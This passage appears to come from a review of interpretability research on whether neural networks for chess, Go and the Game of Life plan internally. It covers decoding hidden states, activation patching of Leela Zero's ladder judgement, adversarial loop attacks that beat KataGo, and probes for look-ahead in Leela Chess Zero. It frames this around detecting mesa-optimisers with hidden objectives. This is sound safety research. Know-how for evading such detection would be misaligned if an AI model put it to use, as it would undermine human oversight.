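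The graph network solves almost any problem of the size it was trained on, and most people would say that it searches. But it isn't clear that it generates several plans and selects the one with the highest value, which Taufeeque and colleagues' definition requires. NicholasKees and janus warn that experiments often test a much narrower hypothesis than the one the researchers care about. For example, researchers who want to know whether a network proposes candidates may test only whether it proposes them in a form that a linear probe can read. A narrow definition can still be useful if the conclusion is as narrow as the test.

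### Storing the results of a search

A network can also learn from the results of search without searching itself. In *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of producing good answers. *Direct optimisation* computes the best response to a situation when it arises, as MCTS does when it builds a new tree for every move. *Amortised optimisation* learns a function from examples of situations and their solutions, and applies it to new situations. The name comes from accounting, because collecting the solutions takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over all the later answers, which each take little.

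In chess, the distinction looks like this:

direct: a*(s) = argmax_a Q(s, a)

amortised: φ* = argmin_φ E[L(a*, f_φ(s))]

In the direct case, a program searches from the position *s* to estimate the value *Q* of each move *a*, and it has to search again for the next position. In the amortised case, training sets the weights φ of the network *f* once, to minimise the loss *L* over a dataset of positions and good moves *a**. After that, choosing a move only requires running the network.

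Leela's policy network is amortised in this sense. According to Jenner and colleagues, the version they studied was trained by supervised learning on MCTS results from an earlier model. In the example position, the training target would be a high probability for "knight to g6" and would not include h4 or the pawn's reply. A network that matched such targets with heuristics alone would reproduce the results of millions of searches without being able to carry one out.

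Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess program that searches, to label 15.3 billion combinations of position and move, which took about 8,864 days of computing time. They then trained transformers to predict the labels. The largest solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero using 400 MCTS simulations and 99.8% for Stockfish, which also remained well ahead in a tournament. The researchers conclude that the network learned an approximate version of Stockfish's algorithm. But the results don't show whether the network computes future moves or estimates the value of the present position very well.

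Millidge restates the question of mesa-optimisation as whether an amortised function might contain a direct optimiser. He thinks the main obstacle is architecture, since direct optimisation usually takes many repeated steps and a forward pass has a fixed length. One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that the space of networks without recurrence is large enough to contain surprises.

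### How much search fits into one forward pass

In a transformer, information passes from each layer only to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another. With its 15 layers, Leela can't run 800 MCTS simulations in sequence, each guided by the results of the last. NicholasKees and janus add that layers don't normally share weights. If an algorithm uses the same subroutine at several stages, such as a function that evaluates positions, the network has to learn it separately for each stage.

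*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) summarises proofs that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of constant depth can solve however long the input is. If standard conjectures hold, such transformers cannot decide whether two points in an arbitrarily large graph are connected.

Real inputs are not arbitrarily large, however. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that the size of graph a transformer can handle grows exponentially with its depth. They calculate that every two extra layers double the size, with 32 layers enough for 128 points and 80 layers enough for 2.1 billion. The merging algorithm that Saparov and colleagues found shows how this is possible. If each point has a record of what it can reach in four steps, one layer can combine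 these records to cover eight steps, and the next layer can cover sixteen. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves, for a particular construction, that each additional layer doubles how far ahead the network can check before every move.

These results weaken the argument that a forward pass is too short for search, but they don't carry over directly to chess. The graph problems list every link in the input, while a chess network is given one position and has to compute the others. With roughly 30 legal moves per position, there are about 27,000 lines of three moves. A network that looks ahead probably has to follow only a few promising lines.

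What a network can represent may also differ from what it learns. Saparov and colleagues first trained a network on random graphs, where the goal was usually one or two steps away, and it did poorly on longer paths. It learned a robust search when they designed the training data so that shortcuts would fail. Even then, larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues varied a network's depth while keeping the number of parameters constant. It solved 54.7% of puzzles with 2 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. They suggest that extra layers may allow a longer internal calculation, but deeper networks may also learn better heuristics.

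The limit applies to a single forward pass. A recurrent network could spread a search over many passes, and so could a language model that writes down intermediate results and reads them back (chain of thought). A study should state whether it is testing one pass or several.

### Four claims a study can make

Studies of planning make claims of different strength, and each needs its own evidence. In the example position, they would be:

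1. Future information is present. A probe can read the rook's move to h4 from the activations before White has moved the knight.
2. The network uses it. Changing the information about h4 changes the probability of "knight to g6" in the expected direction.
3. The network compares alternatives. It represents at least one other line and a value for each, and changing those values changes which line it chooses.
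4. The comparison serves a represented objective. The values depend on something in the network that stands for the aim, such as checkmate. Replacing it with "keep as many pieces as possible" would make the network reject the knight sacrifice.

The first two claims don't establish that the network calculated the line, because a network that recognised a multi-move pattern could also satisfy them. A network can also use information without that information determining its move. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which look-ahead raised the probability of the right move, but Leela still played a different one.

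Jenner and colleagues make the first two claims about Leela and say they did not test the third. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that Leela considers several possible sequences of moves. This supports part of the third claim, but a network could represent two sequences without choosing between them by value. Only the fourth claim would make a network a mesa-optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define it, and to show it, researchers would have to find the network's objective as well as its plans.

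## Decoding hidden layers into board positions

A chess network that works out future positions before it moves probably represents them somewhere in its activations. A direct test for planning is therefore to decode those activations into board positions and inspect them. Wichers, Tao and colleagues tried this in *Visualizing neural network planning* (Alignment Forum, 9 May 2024). Their method recovered hidden states well in a small network that simulated a grid of cells, but it found no evidence of planning in a chess network.

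A tool that decodes hidden layers into whole boards could show any position the network was computing, including one that nobody had thought of. By contrast, to train a probe for the rook's move to h4, a researcher has to know in advance that the move matters.

### One format for present and future

The first part of a network, the *encoder*, turns the input into activations, and a *decoder* does the reverse. Since researchers always know the current position, they can easily train a decoder to recover it from the encoder's output. Wichers and colleagues hypothesise that a network stores the states it considers while planning in the same format as this encoded input. If so, the decoder should also work on later layers. In the earlier example, a layer that held the position after the knight sacrifice would decode to a board with the knight on g6. The logit lens uses a similar idea but shows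 moves instead of positions.

A shared format makes most sense in a recurrent network. The same weights process the encoder's output at the first step and their own output at the next, so it helps if both have the same form. In an ordinary chess network, each layer has its own weights and can learn to use whatever format the previous layer produces.

Wichers and colleagues thought the formats might differ slightly even if the hypothesis was roughly right, which would make the decoded states unclear. They couldn't fix this by training the decoder on the right answers, because nobody knows which states a network considers. Instead they added a loss from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network, the discriminator, to tell real examples from those made by another, the generator, and trains the generator to make examples that the discriminator classifies as real. Here the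 decoder is the generator. It takes activations from the hidden layers as input, and the loss penalises it for producing states that the discriminator can tell from real ones.

The GAN loss rewards a decoded state only for looking real, so a decoder could satisfy it by producing a plausible board that had nothing to do with the network's activations. The researchers therefore needed to test the method on a network whose hidden states they could check.

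### A test with known answers

For the trial they chose Conway's Game of Life, which has no players. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) gives the rule: a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and any other cell dies or stays dead. For example, a horizontal row of three live cells turns into a vertical one and then back.

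The natural way to find the state after three steps is to apply the rule three times. According to *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), a small network with two layers and 23 trainable parameters can represent one step exactly. A network that predicts several steps ahead is therefore likely to compute the states in between.

Wichers and colleagues trained a network to predict the number of live cells after *N* steps from the first state. An encoder processed the first state, a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) ran for a few steps, and a small counting network turned the LSTM's final output into a number. The researchers chose a count instead of the final grid to make the test harder, since it is less obvious that a network needs the intermediate grids to produce a count.

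They trained the decoder to reconstruct the first state from the encoder's output, with the GAN loss added, and then applied it to the LSTM's output at every step. The score is the correlation between the decoded states and the true ones. It leaves out the first state, which the decoder had trained on, but includes the final state, which it had not. They repeated the training from different random starting weights and averaged the scores:

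| Mean correlation | Steps of Life | Steps of the LSTM | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.86 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.81 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.79 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.76 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.76 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.73 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

When the two step counts differ, the LSTM has to skip a state or hold one for longer. In one example with a correlation of 0.87, the LSTM's first two outputs both decoded to something close to the second state of the game, and its last output decoded to a rougher version of the final state. Without the GAN loss, many decoded cells fell somewhere between alive and dead.

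These correlations are too high to come from a decoder that just redraws the starting grid. On a large random grid with half its cells alive, the correlation between the first state and the next is only about 0.12. The LSTM must therefore have computed later states in a form the decoder could read.

But the training helped to produce that form. Wichers and colleagues also trained the counting network to count the live cells in the first state from the encoder's output. The same network therefore took both the encoder's output and the LSTM's final output as input, which encouraged the two to share a format. The method depends on this shared format, and ordinary networks aren't trained this way. The score also includes the final state, which benefits most directly from the training and is one of only two states scored when there are two steps of Life.

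The network also doesn't plan, since it has no actions to choose between and each starting grid has only one future. The test shows that the decoder can recover computed future states under favourable conditions, but not that it can identify a plan.

### What made the states readable

*Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (Wichers, Tao and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by the same researchers, shows how much the favourable conditions matter. Here the network had to output the whole final grid, and the researchers applied the network's output decoder to its intermediate steps. They scored a decoded grid as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched one of the true intermediate states. A score of 1 normally means the decoder recovered every true intermediate state.

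Most of the networks also had an *autoencoder loss*, which trained the encoder and decoder together to reproduce the first grid. With this loss and three steps of Life, the average score was 0.99 over 42 runs. Without it, the average fell to 0.56 over 22 runs. When the researchers kept the loss but gave each step of the network its own weights, the average fell to 0.40 over 20 runs.

All of these networks predicted the final grid with at least 99% accuracy on their training data, so even the ones with low scores had learned the task. They probably computed at least some of the intermediate grids that the decoder failed to recover. The researchers also followed 15 networks through training and found that the decoded intermediate grids became accurate before the final one. The second grid reached 98% similarity to the true state about 5,500 training steps before the fourth and final grid, and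 the third did so about 2,800 steps before it. The researchers think this happened because the network needs the earlier grids to predict the final one.

The paper also tested the GAN loss separately, by using it to retrain only the decoder. With three steps of Life and two steps of the network, the loss raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.71. The score compares the decoded grids with the true ones, so the decoder can't have achieved this gain just by producing plausible grids. The information was already in the activations, in a format that the original decoder couldn't read. But in networks trained without the autoencoder loss, the GAN loss made no difference (0.43 with it and 0.44 without). It seems to correct small mismatches between formats, but not to help when there is no shared format.

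### The chess network

For the more realistic test, Wichers and colleagues took a trained AlphaZero-style chess network and left its weights unchanged. They trained a decoder to draw the current position from the activations after the first layer. They also trained it to draw the position after the network's preferred move, using activations from the last layer before the policy and value heads split. They then applied the decoder to the layers in between, hoping to see positions that the network considered on the way to its choice.

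The decoded boards did not consistently show valid moves. Without the GAN loss, they often looked like the current position with pieces added or removed, apparently at random. In one, a rook disappeared and a queen appeared. Some layers sometimes decoded to valid queen moves, but the GAN loss didn't noticeably help. The post shows examples instead of a score because nobody knows which positions the network considers, if any. The researchers could only judge whether a decoded board differed from the current one by a legal move.

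The resemblance to the current position and the queen moves may both have nothing to do with planning. In the AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied, each layer adds its result to a copy of the previous layer's activations, so information about the current board can persist to the last layer. They followed one activation, which detects a pair of opposing central pawns, through all 20 layers. A decoder trained to draw the current board should therefore recover much of it from every layer.

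They also found patterns in the early layers that appear to map where pieces can move along diagonals. The map in the first layer covers only moves of up to three squares, and later layers extend it. A network needs something like these maps to choose a legal move, even if it never computes a future position. If the chess network that Wichers and colleagues used has similar maps, their decoder might turn information that the queen can reach a square into a picture of a queen standing there. They didn't test this explanation, but because it is possible, the occasional queen moves are only weak evidence of look-ahead.

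Wichers and colleagues say that the network may not search, or that it may search and the method failed to detect the search. Their own experiments make it quite likely that the method failed. The chess network had separate weights for each layer, and nothing in its training encouraged the layers to share a format. In the Life networks, removing either shared weights or the autoencoder loss made many states unreadable. Training the decoder at both ends of the chess network doesn't solve this, because it teaches the decoder two formats without affecting the format in the middle layers.

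Decoding is also difficult in chess because, unlike in Life, a network that compares several lines may have to hold several future positions in the same layer. The decoder draws only one board per layer, so it could blend these positions into a board that matches none of them, with pieces that seem to appear at random. Other researchers have since used narrower tests to find signs of future moves in chess networks. Jenner and colleagues found them in Leela, and *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) found them in a model trained to draw its next move.

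### Whether a plan would look like a board

Wichers and colleagues offer a different explanation. A network has to represent its input in detail, because the best move can depend on the exact square of every piece, but it may not need that detail to plan. A person planning a day thinks of making breakfast and driving to work, not of everything they will see on the way. A chess network might similarly plan to attack on the kingside or develop the queen without computing where all the other pieces will stand. A decoder couldn't reconstruct a complete board from such a plan, because the plan doesn't specify one. They concluded that the method was unlikely to work on real-world networks in its current form, and asked readers for ways to detect more abstract plans.

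This may well be true of some networks, and it fits the earlier point that chess masters think in groups of pieces. But the chess experiment doesn't support it over the simpler explanation that the network stores detailed positions in another format, because either would produce the same meaningless boards.

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, shows that a difference in format alone could be enough. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero's search instead uses a trained network that predicts the next hidden state, a set of activations, from the current hidden state and an action. MuZero certainly plans, and it does so through these states. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced the system, explains that training lets the hidden states take any form that helps to predict values and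 policies.

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. They produced two sets of hidden states for the same successful drive. For the first, they encoded the actual observation at each moment. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and had MuZero predict the later hidden states from the car's actions. The two sets should have matched, but they occupied completely different regions of the space of hidden states. They saw this repeatedly, and they point out that MuZero's training loss does not require the two sets to agree.

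A decoder trained only on encoded observations could therefore fail on MuZero's predictions, even though MuZero uses them to plan. Abstraction is an unlikely cause in MountainCar, because the full state is just the car's position and speed, so a plan has very little detail to omit.

Researchers can make the planned states readable by training the decoder together with the planner. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, did this for Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari video games. They trained the decoder to reconstruct the true observation from the encoded present and from hidden states up to five predicted steps ahead. In the board games, the decoded positions were accurate for a few moves and blurred by the twentieth. The Atari results were worse, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout tended to blur or vanish. The decoder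 didn't weaken the system's play in the board games. But this approach requires access to the network during training, and it relies on MuZero's design to show which activations hold a predicted state. In a finished policy network, researchers would first have to locate such states, if any exist.

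## Tracing how a Go network judges a ladder

A researcher can pick one judgement that seems to require planning and trace how the network makes it, instead of decoding whole positions. In the board game Go, a good candidate is judging whether a ladder works. A ladder is a forced sequence of moves whose outcome can depend on a single distant stone. In 2023, Haoxing Du and colleagues found a small set of activations that largely determines how the Go program Leela Zero judges ladders. Sandmann and colleagues cite this work for its use of the logit lens, but the study's main results come from activation patching.

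### Ladders and ladder breakers

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

A ladder begins when the attacker leaves a group with only one liberty. The defender adds a stone there, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. The defender has to extend again, and the stones form a staircase that runs diagonally across the board. At the edge the defender runs out of room, and the attacker captures the whole group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the group can connect to it and escape, leaving the attacker with many weak stones.

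*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that a ladder hardly branches but often lasts dozens of moves. Judging one therefore seems to require looking ahead along a single line, without much search. Each diagonal step takes about four moves, so a breaker eight steps away comes into play only after about 30 moves.

Ladders have long been difficult for Go programs. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a hand-written routine to work out ladders and adds the answer to its network's input. Du and colleagues chose Leela Zero (a different program from Leela Chess Zero) because its network gets no such help. The input shows only where the stones stood over the last eight turns and whose move it is. The network has 40 layers, or blocks, and about 47 million parameters. Each layer has 256 channels, each a 19-by-19 grid with one activation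 for every point on the board. Du and colleagues studied this network without its outer search.

### One channel with most of the effect

The researchers made 50 pairs of boards. In each pair, Black has started a ladder and is to move, but only one board has a White breaker in the ladder's path. Without the breaker, Leela Zero's policy network gave the move that continues the ladder a mean log probability of −0.925, which corresponds to 39.7%. With the breaker, it gave that move −3.375, or 3.4%. The network can therefore judge at least some ladders in a single forward pass.

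To find out where it does so, the researchers copied activations from the board with a breaker into a forward pass on the board without one. They measured the effect of each patch as a share of the difference between the two boards:

effect = (log p_patched − log p_no breaker) / (log p_breaker − log p_no breaker)

An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network responded as if the breaker were there. Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%. The full difference in average log probability is 2.45, so this effect lowers the average by about 1.96, from −0.925 to −2.88. The probability of the ladder move falls from 39.7% to about 5.6%, close to the 3.4% for a real breaker.

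This patch changes only 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers in the outputs of all 40 layers. The channel with the next largest effect, channel 244, had a much smaller effect of 15.7% in the same layers.

### How far information can travel

Leela Zero is a convolutional network, and each convolution computes the activations at a point from those at the same point and its eight neighbours. Each layer has two convolutions, so information can travel at most two points per layer in any direction.

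On one example board, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the point where Black would continue the ladder. By layer 4, channel 118 differed drastically between the boards with and without the breaker, so the network evaluates the ladder about as early as its structure allows.

This timing makes it unlikely that the network plays the ladder out from the beginning. Information would have to follow the stones to the breaker and then travel back with the result, which would take about eight layers. The network would also have to work through about eight moves of the ladder in each layer on the way out. A signal that spreads from the breaker towards the ladder has to cross the distance only once.

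### What the channel detects

The timing alone does not exclude a calculation that works backwards from the breaker. But Du and colleagues also moved a black stone so that there was no longer a ladder. This changed the policy completely but barely changed the activations in channel 118. The channel therefore can't be a record of how a particular ladder would go. It more likely registers that there is a stone somewhere along a diagonal, which other parts of the network use when there is a ladder.

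The network's mistakes also fit this explanation. It judged ladders less well when their starting section was shorter or longer than the two lengths in the main dataset. Du and colleagues think this is because good players almost never play ladders out, so long ones are rare in the training games. A procedure that worked through the moves should depend much less on how many were already on the board.

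David Wu, who created KataGo, had earlier shown that a network can judge ladders without playing them out. He trained small networks to mark every group caught in a ladder, and three or four layers were enough for ladders of up to about ten points. He then added a component that averages along the diagonals of the board, giving the nearest stones the most weight. This let a network judge ladders well beyond the reach of its convolutions. The averages summarise what stands in the ladder's way and contain no sequence of moves. Leela Zero has no such component, but it could learn a similar shortcut over short distances.

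Nobody has worked out exactly how Leela Zero computes channel 118. Du and colleagues traced its inputs back to 154 layer-channel pairs (41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3). Together these recovered 31.5% of the ladder effect, or about 40% of what channel 118 accounts for. The later part of the mechanism is even more spread out, with most middle layers contributing a little. The researchers decided against tracing all of it because the result would have been enormous and hard to interpret.

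The study therefore shows that Leela Zero has a feature that helps to predict the outcome of a long sequence, and that this feature affects its move. This is not evidence that the network simulates the sequence. To show simulation, researchers would have to find the intermediate moves represented in the network. For example, they could look for a representation of the white stone five steps along the staircase and check whether removing that representation changes the judgement. Du and colleagues did not try this. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found tests for planning in chess, Sokoban and language models, but none that tests a Go network directly. Cruz's 2025 chess study reviews interpretability work on game-playing models and mentions Othello, chess and the block-stacking task Blocksworld, but not Go.

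### Counting liberties and eyes

Du and colleagues had hoped that Go would force a network to learn exact algorithms. Chess programs can learn a lot about particular pieces on particular squares, but a Go network has to recognise how many liberties a group has, whatever its location or shape. Wu doubts that networks learn to do this exactly. In response to the study, he pointed to known positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left. He thinks such networks learn layers of heuristics that almost always work but fail in rare positions.

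He also expects that a network doesn't count literal liberties at all. Strong players care more about how many moves it would take to capture a group. For example, a group may have two liberties, but if the opponent must make a connection elsewhere before safely filling one of them, the capture takes three moves. That move count is more useful for winning than the number of liberties, so it is hard to say when a network has miscounted.

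Wu recommends studying eyes instead. An eye is an empty point, or a small area, that a group surrounds, and a group with two real eyes can't be captured. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he gives the rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule fails when a group forms a loop, because two eyes that look false can then keep the whole group alive. People sometimes get this wrong too, but usually understand it quickly once somebody explains it.

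Counting liberties or eyes on the current board requires no look-ahead, so these errors aren't direct evidence against planning. But they show that a network can play extremely well using rules that are only approximately right, and it might use such rules to judge the results of long sequences too.

### Attacks with loops

Wang and colleagues showed how badly such rules can fail. They trained an adversary, a second Go program, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, so they prevented that and trained another. The new one gets KataGo to build a large loop of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the loop and captures it. It otherwise plays so poorly that human amateurs can beat it.

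KataGo is a strong player even when it uses only its policy network. Wang and colleagues estimate that it then plays at the level of a weak professional, and that it becomes superhuman with more than about 128 search simulations, or visits, per move. The adversary beat it at every level of search they tried:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
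| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. It often detected the danger only one move before it lost the loop, when it was too late. In 25 of the games that it lost with 10 million visits, the last position it could still have won came, on average, about eight moves before the capture. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

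Wu suspects that information about liberties travels around the loop inside the network, which can't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found a few channels in layer 26 whose activations changed strongly when they broke a loop by altering one stone. They caution that these channels may not be the root of the problem.

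KataGo still loses to these attacks when it runs MCTS, which is certainly a form of planning, so the losses don't show that it doesn't plan. Its search relies on the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and can go wrong when the network misjudges a loop. A planner inside a network could have the same weakness. The attacks are good evidence that the network lacks a general algorithm for deciding whether groups are safe, but much weaker evidence about whether it computes future moves.

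Comparing KataGo with and without search in ordinary positions is more informative about what the network misses. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested it on endgame puzzles whose perfect moves another program can calculate. On 22 difficult puzzles, KataGo's strong policy network found a correct move 58.2% of the time, and a search of only 100 visits raised this to 73.6%. The network alone evidently misses some moves that even a small search can find. But longer searches did not reliably help. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one as the search continued because it couldn't tell the values of the two moves apart.

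### Attempts at defence

More training on loops did not fully fix KataGo's weakness, which suggests that the problem was not just a lack of examples. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with loops, including pairs of similar positions with different numbers of liberties. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

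Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. By May 2024 KataGo had trained on many more loop positions, but a new adversary beat it in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained their own version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round it learned to beat an adversary, and the adversary then learned a new attack. This version rarely lost to attacks it had trained against, but a fresh adversary trained with less than 5% as much computation won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, that adversary won only 4%. To a human player, the new loops differ from the old ones only in minor details.

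Wu suggested that convolutional networks might be especially vulnerable because they learn a local rule for whether a group is alive, which fails on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. It reached roughly the level of top human players, but an adversary still used loops to beat it in 78% of games. They conclude that convolution isn't the cause of the vulnerability and suspect training by self-play, in which a program only plays opponents with the same blind spots.

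In the All Things Go podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because groups can differ in their liberties, eyes and surroundings in too many ways for training to cover every combination.

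## Testing for look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero represents the move it will make on its next turn, and whether this representation affects the move it makes now. They found good evidence of both in thousands of difficult positions. By contrast, the Go study never looked inside the network for the intermediate moves of a ladder.

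Each player's turn counts as one move here. In the knight sacrifice described earlier, which is one of the puzzles, the first move is the knight's move to g6, the second is the pawn's capture on g6, and the third is the rook's checkmate on h4.

### Where a future move might be

Leela's policy head scores each possible move using the final activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves (the source) and the one it lands on (the target). Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers also store information about a future move on the squares it involves. If so, the activations at h4 in the example should matter for the knight's move, even though the knight never goes there.

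Leela normally receives the last eight board positions as input, and it is hard to invent a plausible history for an altered board. The researchers therefore first trained Leela a little further to work from the current board alone. The new version played as well as the old one.

### Choosing the puzzles

If a simple rule finds the best move in a position, the network has no need to look ahead there. Jenner and colleagues therefore wanted positions that are hard to judge by rules. They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both players, of at least three moves. To remove the easy ones they used Little Demon 2, a weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

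- Little Demon 2 gave none of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability above 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The researchers use only puzzles that Leela solves because they have to know which future move to look for. When Leela fails a puzzle, it might be following any of many wrong lines. For a similar reason, they require that the opponent have only one good reply. With two good replies, the third move would depend on which one the opponent chose.

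About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at puzzles and did not adjust them to improve their results. Cruz, who reused the puzzles, gives somewhat stricter thresholds of 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply.

The filter removes only the puzzles that Little Demon 2 can solve. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could have learned more elaborate heuristics that work on the remaining puzzles.

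### Choosing what to change

Activation patching needs a second, corrupted position for each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square. They then discarded most of them, again with Little Demon 2's help.

A useful corruption had to make the original move bad, so the researchers required Leela's probability for that move to fall below 10%. The corruption also had to have little effect on Little Demon 2, whose log odds for the move could fall by no more than 0.2. The researchers rejected changes that made the position clearly better for the player, since these often just created a more attractive move, such as capturing a queen. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

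The weaker network's reaction matters because patching traces whatever differs between the two positions. Suppose the corruption added a black pawn that attacked g6. A network with a simple rule about guarded squares would stop recommending the knight's move, and patching would find that rule. A change that stops Leela from recommending the move but hardly affects Little Demon 2 is more likely to matter because of something later in the line.

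### One puzzle, layer by layer

The researchers patched activations from the corrupted position into the network's run on the original position, one square in one layer at a time, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell.

In the knight puzzle, the corrupted position differs from the original on h6. This square is on the same file as h4, so a change there can spoil the rook's checkmate. As Jenner and colleagues show, the square that matters most changes as the forward pass goes on:

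1. In an early layer, patching h6 has the largest effect. The inputs differ only there, and the information hasn't yet spread.
2. In the middle layers, the largest effect is at h4, where the rook will give checkmate two moves later.
3. In the late layers, it is at g6, the square from which the policy head computes the score of the knight's move.

One would expect this order if the network first computes whether the rook's move succeeds and then uses the result to evaluate the knight's move.

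The average over all the puzzles shows the same pattern. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 37%. The third move's target had more than three times the effect, even though choosing the largest effect in each puzzle favours the other squares.

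The squares of the opponent's move were not similarly important, even though whether the rook can give checkmate depends on the pawn's capture. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. They also don't know why the network seems to store so much more information on target squares than on source squares.

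### The heads that carry the information

If information about the third move is at h4 and the policy head needs it at g6, attention heads have to move it there. Each of Leela's 360 heads computes a 64-by-64 table of weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other square.

Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target (h4 to g6 in the example). When the researchers set only this entry to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

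A single attention entry can have a strikingly large effect, given that Leela computes about 1.5 million of them for each position. L12H12's location also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target matters most after layer 12. But the loss was smaller than 1.5 in most of the puzzles, so L12H12 probably isn't the only route.

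Other heads seem to help work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues inspected the attention tables by hand and found 22 "knight heads", 27 "bishop heads" and 29 "rook heads", whose weights closely follow the legal moves of those pieces. In a knight head, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away. If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack.

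To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would stand there. They left the connection to the piece's source square intact so the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, since otherwise there might be no consequences left to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other piece types, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

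This result goes further than the others because it concerns the effects of a future move as well as the move itself. However, the piece-movement heads probably also have simpler functions. For example, a rook head may encode which squares a rook attacks in the current position, and the experiment would disrupt that too.

The same interventions also lowered the value head's estimate of the chance of winning. This adds little independent evidence, since the policy and value heads take their input from the same 15 layers.

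### Reading the third move with a probe

The last experiment was to read the third move from the activations. Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on the way L12H12 connects two squares. Given the first move's target *t*₁, it estimates the probability that the third move's target *t*₃ is square *y*:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( **h**_yᵀ Uᵀ V **h**_t₁ + c )

Here **h**_y stands for the activations at square *y*, and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned. The probe gives each of the 64 squares a score that depends on its activations and those at g6, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same kind then finds the source square. The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest.

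The probe's accuracy at finding the third move's target mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The researchers also trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, which still passes on information about the current board. A probe that could solve the puzzles by itself should do well there too, but this one was right only 15% of the time. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the analysis on 23,601 puzzles chosen by the same criteria, and their probe reached 90%.

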